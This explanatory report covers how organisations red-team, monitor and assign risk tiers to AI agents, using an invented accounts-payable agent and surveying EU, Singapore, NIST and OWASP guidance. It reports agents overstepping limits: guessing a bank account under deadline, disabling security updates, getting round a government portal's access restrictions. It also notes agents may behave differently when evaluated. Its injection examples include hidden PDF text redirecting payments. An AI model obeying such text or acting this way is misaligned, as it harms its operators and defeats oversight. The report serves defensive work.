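# Automated red-teaming, continuous monitoring and risk tiers for AI agents inside organisations

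## How agents work inside organisations and how they fail

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as email, a database or a command line. Organisations now let agents answer mail, change records, write and run code, and move money. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents, and the payments company Stripe, which each week merges more than 1,300 code changes that agents wrote and people reviewed. Three safeguards apply to such systems. Automated red-teaming uses software, usually another AI model, to attack a system repeatedly and find its failures before others do. Continuous monitoring examines what agents do, as they do it or soon after. Risk tiers are classes of workflow that determine how much testing, monitoring and human review each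 workflow gets.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot returns text, which a person can check before acting on it. An agent's model also returns text, but some of that text is a request to use a tool. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. In the programmer Simon Willison's definition, an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

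Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses an expense claim as its example. The model transcribes photographs of receipts, picks out the vendor and amount, and files the claim through the company's system. The system flags a hotel bill above the nightly cap. The model has no record of the cap, so it asks the employee whether it may open the expense policy on the shared drive. Once the employee agrees, it reads the policy and continues. Nobody specified these steps in advance. A trajectory is the full record of such a run (inputs, any available reasoning, tool calls and results). An agentic workflow is a business process in which one or more agents take steps that change something outside the conversation.

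People check on a run far less often than the agent acts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes this in its definition of an agentic system. These infrequent checks also explain much of the added risk. Someone can usually correct a chatbot's false statement before it has any effect, but an agent can use a false belief in a tool call, change a record, and then read that record as apparently sound input to the next step.

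An agent's harness gives the model its tools, permissions, instructions and memory. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that it also determines when checks run, how the system recovers from failures and when the run may stop. Permissions can be set for individual actions. In Anthropic's own products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that the agent reads a calendar freely but waits for approval before it sends an invitation. Performance also depends on the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports a test of 50 programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved one task (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. These numbers are too small to put much weight on the ratio, but they are enough to show that the model's name alone is a poor description of the system.

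### An accounts-payable agent

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A mid-sized manufacturer has an agent that handles about 200 supplier invoices each working day. It reads suppliers' emails, matches their invoices to orders, updates their bank details, and schedules payments. The bank sends the scheduled payments in one batch at 4 p.m.

| Tool | What the agent does with it | Can the company undo it? |
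|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, reading | Opens suppliers' emails and PDF attachments | Nothing to undo |
| Mailbox, sending | Answers suppliers' questions | No |
| Orders and delivery records, reading | Checks what the company ordered and received | Nothing to undo |
| Invoice ledger, writing | Enters invoices and matches them to orders | Yes, by correcting the entry |
| Supplier register, writing | Edits contacts and bank details | Yes, until a payment uses the new details |
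| Payment scheduler, writing | Adds an invoice to the day's batch | Yes, until 4 p.m.; afterwards only if the money can be recovered |

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on timing. If an agent enters the wrong bank details at 10 a.m., anyone with access to the database can restore the old ones, but once a payment goes out at 4 p.m., restoring them doesn't recover the money sent to a stranger.

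Real products of this kind have more safeguards than the manufacturer's agent. The agent in Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* monitors a mailbox, extracts the data from PDF invoices, looks for the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice that a supervisor can review. It can create a record for a new supplier, but the software blocks that record until a person releases it. Microsoft notes that companies usually approve a supplier's bank account by telephoning the supplier's finance department. It also recommends not giving suppliers the address of the monitored mailbox, so that employees see each invoice first and can spot fraud. Microsoft says the agent works under its own user identity, which keeps its actions separate from its supervisors' in the audit trail. The manufacturer's agent also has its own identity, but the manufacturer has given up most of the other safeguards for speed. Suppliers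 write to the agent directly, and it can change the bank account they are paid into.

### What goes wrong

Suppose the company discovers that £18,000 has gone to an account that does not belong to its supplier. The payment could have several causes, and the ledger would look the same for all of them.

An attacker may plant instructions that divert an agent from its task, which is called prompt injection. The injection is "indirect" when the attacker hides the instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. For example, an attacker might add a line of white text to a PDF invoice, instructing the agent to update the supplier's account number before paying. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails and one of them causes it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the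 attacker.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why developers cannot simply fix prompt injection. An application joins its own instructions and the outsider's text into one prompt, and the model predicts the next fragment of text from the whole. SQL injection, a database flaw that looks similar, let text from a web form run as a command. Programmers fixed it by passing commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no such division inside it. Training the model to favour the operator's instructions, or marking the outside text as data, makes a successful attack less likely, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

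A forged letter announcing new bank details can fool an agent without prompt injection. It would fool a hurried clerk too, and the old remedy is to telephone the supplier. With injection, hidden text can also direct the agent to use its other tools.

A misaligned action is a harmful or unauthorised act that an agent takes without any attacker, usually in pursuit of its task. Suppose a bank rejects a payment because the supplier's account is closed. An agent instructed to clear all overdue invoices by Friday might find another account number in an old email and enter it without asking anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require reboots. Misaligned actions also happen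 in practice. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that got round access restrictions on an Australian government portal while researching spending on medicines.

Anthropic distinguishes between an overeager agent, which oversteps to get its job done, and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 the company wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice, though it tests every model for misalignment before release.

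The agent may also have simply made a mistake, such as entering one supplier's bank details in the record of another with nearly the same name. Anthropic's examples of honest mistakes come from software work, where an agent confuses a shared resource with a test copy, or another person's code branch with its own. When agents handle money, plain errors may be the most common problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models through simulated airline customer service and had another model check the transcripts for breaches of four rules, including verifying the customer's identity and refusing unauthorised changes. Wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent breach for every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often than the older ones.

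In all these stories, the money was lost because one agent could both edit bank details and schedule payments. Excessive permissions do not cause a loss by themselves, but they determine its size. David C advises assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the agent holds. The same post repeats a rule of thumb that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. The manufacturer's agent breaks this rule by design, since it can schedule payments while reading strangers' emails.

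The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent that an organisation gives broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alert because the logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy its task requires.

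Anthropic's view is that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause, and a hold on changed bank details would have stopped the £18,000 payment in every version. The cause matters afterwards because it determines the repair. For example, better filtering of PDFs won't stop an agent from guessing account numbers under a deadline.

### Why one test before launch is not enough

Testing an agent thoroughly before switching it on may not be enough, because what was tested can change afterwards. Hsu and colleagues argue that the test should cover the whole deployment, meaning the model and its version, the harness and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the environment, the responsible owner, and the date on which all this was in force. They treat an agent with read-only access in a test environment as a different risk from the same product with live credentials. When the supplier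 updates the model or someone adds a tool, a deployment that was safely bounded can stop being so without anyone in the institution deciding that it should. They therefore propose that such changes void or narrow the earlier test result. Their paper is a working draft, but this point hardly depends on its details. The data an agent receives also changes, and in the manufacturer's case outsiders write it.

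The same system can also perform differently from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because both are predictable. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. Consistency was low for all 15 models, including those of mid-2026, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also altered results, much more for some models than for others. Surprisingly, the same agents coped well with technical faults such as tool timeouts.

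A later study, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It tested five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, again with five identical runs of each. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of tasks did not get the same result (pass, partial pass or fail) in all five runs. The researchers describe a single run as a sample rather than a measurement.

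These figures measure success at ordinary work. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If a hidden instruction works on one attempt in twenty and attempts are independent, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing it fail every time, and may well conclude that the agent is safe. An attacker who can email the agent every day can keep trying after ten failures.

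The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so test results may also mislead. Longer testing before launch would not solve this problem.

### How the three safeguards work together

In automated red-teaming, an attacking model can write hundreds of variants of a poisoned invoice, test them on the agent and refine those that influence its behaviour. OpenAI uses this method to develop new prompt injections against its own systems. The usual result is an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Readers easily confuse the two. If a test makes ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and exactly one attempt succeeds in 30 of those scenarios, the attack success rate is 3% of attempts but 30% of scenarios. The larger figure is the relevant one for the manufacturer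 if an attacker can retry freely.

Monitoring deals with what the tests missed. A monitor is a rule, a classifier or an AI model that checks an agent's activity and flags what looks wrong. It may read only the tool calls, or also the chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Offline monitoring reviews actions after they have happened, so a check at midnight would find the £18,000 eight hours after it left. Online monitoring can hold an action before it takes effect, but it causes delays and false alarms during working hours. Neither helps with activity the monitor never receives, so the first figure to ask for is coverage, the share of agent activity that reaches the monitor. The agencies point out that tools can be a blind spot because they may do their work outside the monitored boundary. Failed calls deserve attention as well as successful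 ones, since an attacker usually needs several tries, and David C suggests that the failures can reveal an attack early.

Organisations cannot give every agent the deepest testing and a human reviewer, nor does every agent need them. In Goli's comparison, an agent that summarises public documents does not need the controls of one that moves money. A risk tier is a class, assigned to a workflow or a single action, that determines its testing, monitoring and human review. The tier also sets intervention triggers, which are predefined conditions for pausing the agent until a person responds, alerting a person, or stopping the agent. For the manufacturer, one trigger might be a payment to a changed account, which would wait until someone had telephoned the supplier. Assigning a tier takes judgement. Syed and colleagues place the management of financial accounts in the second-highest of their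 four tiers, for harm that is significant but recoverable, a description that fits a wrong ledger entry better than a transfer to a thief.

Risk tiers, red-teaming and monitoring each support the others. The tier determines where testers focus and which actions the monitor holds. Red-teaming tests the monitor as well as the agent. If a poisoned invoice gets the agent to change a bank account and the monitor doesn't flag it, the company has found a fault in both. When the monitor flags an invoice in live work and a person confirms the attack, testers add the invoice to the test set and run it again after every change of model, tool or permission. If the attack keeps succeeding, the company can move the workflow up a tier or remove the agent's access to the supplier register.

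Monitoring can prompt new red-team tests and tier reviews only for the activity it covers. If it covers the ledger but not outgoing mail, an agent can send one supplier's bank details to another without being flagged, so nobody writes a new test or has a reason to revisit the agent's risk tier.

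## What laws, standards and expert guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest binding law that sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties accordingly. Most other official texts on agents are non-binding advice. The Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents fall under the Act's general definition of an AI system, and that the duties that apply depend on what an organisation uses the agent for.

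### How an agent becomes "high-risk"

The Act's heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. A system can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, managing workers, assessing people's creditworthiness, education, law enforcement and running critical infrastructure. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile people.

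Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, not its technology. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one with the same model and harness that summarises meetings is not. A company can also make an agent high-risk by changing its use. If it sets a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, it legally becomes the system's "provider" and takes on the duties that normally fall on the developer. An organisation that only uses a system as intended is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

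Nannini and colleagues list common business agents, including one almost identical to the manufacturer's. They classify it as subject to data-protection law, but not as high-risk unless it also assesses creditworthiness. The high-risk rules protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and an agent that sends £18,000 of the manufacturer's own money to a thief endangers none of these. A company that copied the Act's categories into its own risk tiers would therefore control its CV-screening agent closely and put almost no controls on its payments agent.

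The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### What providers and deployers must do

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep identifying and reducing its risks throughout the system's life, and to test it before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The provider must set these thresholds itself, such as the attack success rate it will tolerate in an agent that screens CVs. Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, which covers prompt injection. The Act's explicit requirement for adversarial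 testing, however, applies to the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and testing a model alone reveals little about the harness and tools around it.

Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 15 also requires providers to enforce permissions outside the prompt. For example, a model may ignore an instruction not to delete files, particularly after a prompt injection, so the provider has to leave the delete function out of the tools the agent can call.

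The EU AI Act requires both providers and deployers to monitor high-risk systems. Providers must build systems that log events automatically (Article 12) and must keep collecting and analysing performance data after the sale (Article 72). Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months and monitor the system in operation. It also requires them to suspend the system and notify the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it endangers people. A deployer can examine individual runs, but only the provider can notice that fifty customers have had the same failure. None of these articles sets a minimum for how much of a system's activity must be monitored.

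An agent can also change after it has passed its assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Drift is harder to spot than a new model version, for example when an agent accumulates memory across sessions or finds new ways to combine its tools. Nannini and colleagues propose that providers keep regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies and compare its behaviour with the original baseline. They conclude that nobody can lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if its drift is untraceable. They describe this as current law, but since the postponement it can be true only from December 2027 at the earliest. Their reasoning still holds, because a provider with no record of what the agent was like when it passed cannot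 show that it is still the same agent.

### Irreversible actions and the human overseer

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The amount of oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context.

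Nannini and colleagues call for ways to intervene as an agent works when its actions are irreversible, such as making a payment, emailing a third party or deploying code. They want confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, undo functions where feasible, and limits on autonomy that the deployer can adjust. Because Article 14 asks for measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", they consider prior approval necessary only if the risk assessment finds that irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a manager would hardly need to approve an interview reminder, even though it cannot be recalled if it goes to the wrong applicant.

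An agent can keep working while one of its actions is on hold. Nannini and colleagues suggest software that works out which planned steps depend on the held action and lets the others proceed. At the manufacturer, a change to one supplier's bank details would wait for a telephone call, along with any payments to that supplier, while the agent continued processing other suppliers' invoices. This matters for safety as well as convenience, because a company is likely to loosen a control that delays 200 invoices over a problem with one.

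Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis of Article 14 by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who warns that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that they could not realistically have prevented. Suppose the manufacturer makes a clerk approve every payment. The clerk sees a supplier's name and an amount, but not the email that changed the account number, and has to clear 200 payments before 4 p.m. The clerk will probably approve the £18,000, and the records will then show that a human authorised it. According to Fink, more intensive oversight also goes with weaker safeguards elsewhere. A provider that can point to a human reviewer has less reason to reduce its system's failures.

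The Act partly answers this objection by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A clerk without the time or information to investigate would hardly meet that standard. But the Act does not limit how many decisions one person may review in an hour, and only experiments can establish whether reviewers catch errors even in good conditions. The objection applies to companies that rely on approval as their only safeguard. It is much weaker where software already blocks most bad payments and a person decides only the few that need a phone call.

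### Singapore's advice on when a person should step in

Singapore's government has been more specific than the EU about when an agent should wait for a person, although its framework is voluntary. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour or boundaries that the user sets. A payment to a changed account is both high-stakes and irreversible. Forty changes of bank details in one morning would be an outlier even if each looked harmless, but a monitor needs a baseline for a normal morning to detect it.

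The authority also wants organisations to check after launch that an agent still works as expected and has not drifted. In a case study of OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, it recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent cannot tamper with.

In May 2026, a broader group took up the same questions at an international AI safety meeting in Singapore, whose findings drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Because nobody can approve every step an agent takes in a long task, the group's principle of human oversight is that people should make decisions at defined intervention points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. People can approve actions in advance, watch the agent and step in when needed, review its actions in batches, or use another AI model to help them check. Developers should build the means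 for an agent to pause and ask, and deployers should decide where it has to.

The group also wants organisations to begin with many approvals and give an agent more autonomy as it demonstrates its reliability. This is sensible, and managers treat new employees in much the same way, but a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the manufacturer's agent handles 1,000 invoices, a week's work, without a mistake, the company still cannot confidently exclude an error rate of three invoices a week. An agent that mishandles 0.3% of invoices would have about a 5% chance of such a week (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, if errors are independent). If no attacker wrote to the agent during that time, its record contains no evidence about attacks. After a model update, the existing record covers only the previous version of the agent.

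The same experts address the last of these problems in a separate principle, which calls for continuous monitoring of whether the agent still behaves as it did when the organisation approved it. This monitoring should be independent of the agent's own reports. The experts recommend stopping an agent in stages, by slowing it down, pausing it, isolating it and only then shutting it down. Whoever controls the environment should also be able to reverse the agent's effects. At the manufacturer, for example, stopping the agent at 3 p.m. would achieve little if the fraudulent payment stayed in the 4 p.m. batch.

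### American agencies and OWASP

US federal guidance on agents is voluntary, and much of it is unfinished. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three strands of work: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The purpose is largely commercial, since NIST expects companies to hold back from using agents they do not trust. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds that the agency will produce voluntary guidelines and develop security evaluations. Neither text contains risk tiers, pass marks for tests or intervention triggers.

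The launch came during a public consultation on agent security. In their replies, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both described approval fatigue, in which users who see too many confirmation prompts begin to accept them without looking. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

NIST's own detailed work is still being drafted. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. In late October 2026 it still listed single agents and groups of agents only as proposed use cases. In November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations, with comments open until 18 December. Shared names for attacks will help compare test results, but testers will still need a separate limit on how many successful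 attacks are acceptable. NIST is also working on identity, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) is the second post in its series on the subject.

The most practical American text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super Intelligence" here means AI; NIST explains that an executive order of September 2026 requires agencies to use the new term. The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers.

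The agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Obeying a prompt injection does not count, because the attacker instructed the agent. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. If the manufacturer's agent paid £18,000 into an account number it had guessed, that would be a control incident, but not if hidden text in a PDF had caused the payment. They also use the term "near-miss", which would cover a guessed account number that someone corrected at 3:30 p.m., before the payment went out. Recording near-misses takes little effort, and they are the only warning a company gets before it loses money.

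NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to decide in advance how they will respond to defined scenarios and to automate the enforcement, which is close to having a set of intervention triggers. Organisations should also be able to block or terminate an agent quickly, and should practise doing so. They should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. Before relying on a control, they should have both people and AI systems attack it, but use AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. For the manufacturer, by analogy, that means running automated red-teaming on a copy of the payment system. The agencies also want each organisation to score the severity of incidents, although they list severity scores as an area for future work.

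According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), the same guidance also recommends that developers have "shut down policies" for taking a model or test offline, and that senior executives be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, testified to Congress that month that developers already rely on AI monitoring in roughly this way, because there is too much data for researchers to read. People can still examine what the AI monitors select, and ordinary software can enforce limits, such as a block on network access, without relying on a model's judgement.

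OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, is the list of threats behind the advice on "least agency". It is also voluntary, and it is most useful to testers, who can try to provoke each kind of failure it lists. Nannini and colleagues report that tool misuse and privilege escalation are the most common category. Against cascading failures, where one fault spreads through connected agents, OWASP recommends limiting how much damage can spread and checking every sensitive tool call against rules written in code. The manufacturer could write a rule that refuses any payment to an account less than ten days old, even if a supplier's email had led the model to attempt one. The list ranks threats, not workflows, so a company still needs another basis for its tiers.

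### Where the texts differ, and what their agreement is worth

Official bodies classify agents by quite different criteria. Singapore's Government Technology Agency bases its framework on what an agent can do. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, advises classifying AI systems by how critical the setting is, how intelligent the system is and how widely it is deployed. The manufacturer's agent would be classified differently under each approach.

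| Source | Basis for sorting | Likely result for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding) | Intended use | Not high-risk |
| Singapore's Government Technology Agency (voluntary) | Capabilities | Closer control, because it can change records and start payments |
| China's TC260 (guidance) | Criticality, intelligence and scale | Probably light control, as an office system in one company |
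| Experts at the Singapore meeting (voluntary) | Risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action | Reads freely, but waits for a person before changing bank details |

The last approach suits the manufacturer best, since most of the agent's actions are harmless and only a few can lose money. It also takes the most work, because someone has to classify every action.

The texts also differ in whose losses they cover. A company can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, which deals with risks to the organisation and so would cover the £18,000 loss. The quality-management standard that European bodies are drafting for the AI Act deals with risks to people outside the provider, and Nannini and colleagues warn that certification under one standard cannot substitute for the other.

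Nearly all of this guidance recommends the same broad principles: giving agents few permissions, keeping logs, testing before launch, monitoring afterwards and having a reliable way to stop them. This agreement is good evidence of what specialists consider sensible, but it would be stronger if the documents were independent of one another. People from NIST and the European Commission reviewed OWASP's work, and the experts in Singapore based their principles partly on existing government frameworks and on what the large AI companies said they were already doing.

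Official guidance rarely reports whether organisations that followed it lost less money or stopped more attacks, and the Singapore group lists research on which practices work in real use as a priority. The guidance also sets few thresholds. It doesn't give the attack success rate at which a company should withdraw an agent, or the share of activity its monitors should cover. The European technical standards may provide some numbers, and providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. Most of those standards were still working drafts in early 2026, and Nannini and colleagues doubt that researchers have yet published adequate methods for measuring drift in multi-agent systems.

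## Proposed schemes for sorting workflows into risk tiers

Official guidance leaves most organisations to draw up their own risk tiers. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several ways to do this, but they disagree about whether a tier should apply to a whole system, a workflow, a single action or a running session.

### What to classify, and by which factors

Syed and colleagues classify whole systems by the likely consequences of failure. They place financial accounts in their second-highest tier, so everything the accounts-payable agent does would fall there, even opening a delivery note. One label per system is enough to decide how thoroughly to test it before launch, but it helps little in deciding which of several hundred daily actions should wait for human review.

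*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) classifies agents by the work they do. A bank would keep a register of its agents and rank each by its autonomy (the number of steps between human checkpoints), the reversibility of its actions, and its "blast radius" (how much it can affect when it fails). An agent that makes external payments with little review then belongs in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both use the same model. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build themselves, grades agents on a longer list of factors, with three levels for each, including the sensitivity of the data, the routes by which data can leave, and whether the agent controls other agents.

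Six factors cover most of what the various schemes use.

| Factor | The accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| Size of harm | From one wrong ledger entry to a whole day's payments |
| Reversibility | High for ledger entries, low for payments after 4 p.m. |
| Data sensitivity | Suppliers' bank details and contracts |
| Exposure to outside content | High, because suppliers email the agent directly |
| Permissions | Can edit bank details and schedule payments |
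| Model capability | May change with every model update |

Most of these factors vary from one action to the next. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore assigns a tier to each tool call, based on both the tool and the details of the call. Deleting a filtered selection of records is less risky than deleting all of them with the same command. For the manufacturer, paying an account it has used for three years differs in risk from paying one the agent entered this morning, though the agent uses the payment scheduler for both.

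*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple three-tier scheme. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions and logs them, notifies the user of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before anything high-risk, irreversible or expensive.

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The manufacturer's agent has all three once it opens a supplier's email.

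The company could split the job between two sessions. One would read the email and fill in a form, and a new session that never sees the email would update the records. Hidden instructions would be unlikely to get through a field that accepts only digits, but a forged account number would pass. Meta's rule is meant only to limit prompt injection, so the company would still need to telephone the supplier to confirm the number.

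### A rule table

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, sorts tasks with a fixed list of rules. The scheme is for agents that write code in regulated industries such as banking, and it describes each task by four attributes:

- **Regulatory impact:** strategic or not. A function is strategic if a regulator requires human involvement in it. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy includes credit approval and the approval of transfers.
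- **Customer proximity:** direct, indirect or internal.
- **Reversibility:** irreversible, partial or full.
- **Data sensitivity:** personal, business or public.

The first matching rule determines the tier:

1. A strategic task goes to Tier 1.
2. A task that directly affects customers goes to Tier 2.
3. A task that indirectly affects customers and involves personal data goes to Tier 2.
4. A task that indirectly affects customers and is irreversible goes to Tier 2.
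5. If confidence in the classification is below a set threshold, the task goes to Tier 1.
6. A task with a direct software dependency on a strategic function goes to Tier 1, and one with a more distant dependency goes to Tier 2.
7. Everything else goes to Tier 3.

| Tier | Human involvement | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1, human in the loop | A person approves the approach before the agent writes code, and later authorises deployment | Classification log, reviewer's identity, times, decision and reasons, edits, signed authorisation |
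| 2, human over the loop | The agent writes and tests the code, and a person approves deployment | Classification log, record of how the agent produced the code, test results, security scans, approval |
| 3, automated with monitoring | Nobody approves in advance; people deal with exceptions | Pipeline log, test results, deployment record, monitoring baseline, confirmation that no anomaly occurred |

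In Kang's examples, lowering the threshold for approving loans is Tier 1, adding a date filter to a mobile banking app is Tier 2, and making an internal tool retry after an error is Tier 3. The main advantage of a table like this is that an auditor can see which rule decided each case.

Kang also offers short proofs that making a task riskier never reduces its oversight and that uncertainty always leads to the top tier. The printed rules have neither property, because they check whether work is customer-facing before they check confidence. Rule 5 puts an internal task in Tier 1 if its classification is uncertain. If the same task directly affected customers, rule 2 would apply first and put it in Tier 2, so the riskier task would get less human involvement. An internal task that is irreversible and uses personal data can also end up in Tier 3, where nobody approves it. A company could repair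 the table by applying every rule, keeping the strictest result, and adding a rule for irreversible internal work.

The evidence for the scheme is weak. Kang checked it against the Thai policy and found that it addressed all 17 applicable requirements, but no regulator has confirmed that reading. Kang also estimates that companies would keep 91% of the speed of ungoverned coding agents. This figure is a weighted average that assumes 70% of tasks are in Tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed, 20% are in Tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% are in Tier 1 and keep 55%. Nobody had used the scheme in production, so nobody had measured how often it picks the right tier.

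### A weighted score

AgentRunner, which Pan and Hou (2026) describe in *Beyond Autonomy*, gives each task a numerical score. It runs on a commercial platform that chain businesses use to manage their branches. The score is:

*R* = 0.35 × operation + 0.25 × objects + 0.25 × boundaries + 0.15 × failures

"Operation" is 0 for reading, 0.3 for changing one record, 0.7 for changing a batch, and 1.0 for the most severe operations. "Objects" is the number of affected records, scaled from 0 to 1. "Boundaries" is 1 if the task crosses between brands or locations and 0 otherwise. "Failures" is the share of similar tasks that failed in the past 30 days. Pan and Hou set the weights using 120 tasks that experts had labelled.

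A task goes to the Light tier if it scores no more than 0.25, changes nothing and stays within a single scope. The agent then works without a reviewer. Other tasks scoring up to 0.60 go to the Standard tier, where a separate AI model called the critic reviews the plan before the agent carries it out, and another model checks the result of critical writes. In the Full tier, all results are checked, and a further model attempts repairs. The printed formula also sends every write to Standard, however high its score, but Pan and Hou describe Full as the tier for batch changes, so they probably mean that anything above 0.60 goes there.

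These are tiers of AI review. People are involved through a separate gateway, which checks every tool call's permissions and scope, scores its risk, and holds medium-risk and high-risk calls until a person confirms them. Pan and Hou give no formula for the risk score.

AgentRunner can raise a task's tier while the agent is working on it. This happens if:

- the agent selects a tool that changes something during a Light task
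- the critic finds a risk that the plan did not disclose
- the task expands to more records or crosses a boundary
- the gateway rates a call as medium or high risk.

The working agent cannot lower its own tier. Only the orchestrator, the model that assigned the tier, can do so, and only once the reason for raising it no longer applies. A human administrator can also override the tier.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise risk, illustrates why this restriction makes sense. When the task included a check for sensitive data before sharing a customer file, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 described the contents as sensitive personal data that needed explicit approval. Without that check, it described them as standard marketing contacts and went ahead. Two other models changed their descriptions similarly. This is only one scenario, but a tier that depends on the agent's own description of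 its data could change just as easily. AgentRunner's restriction is a partial solution, since the orchestrator is also a language model and outside text might mislead it too.

Pan and Hou tested AgentRunner on 537 real tasks from four weeks of operation. It completed 88.9% of them, compared with 85.2% when every task went through Full review. It also cost 4.1 cents per task instead of 9.8 and took about half as long. This is decent evidence that selective review saves money, at least on this platform.

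The evidence on safety is much weaker. Pan and Hou report a rate of unreviewed high-risk operations of 0.5%, compared with 0.6% under Full review throughout. If these are shares of all tasks, each amounts to about three tasks, too few to establish that the two approaches are equally safe. Removing the critic raised the rate to 6.3%, but the increase is partly a matter of definition, because the critic is one of the reviewers. The rate also does not measure whether the reviews prevented harm.

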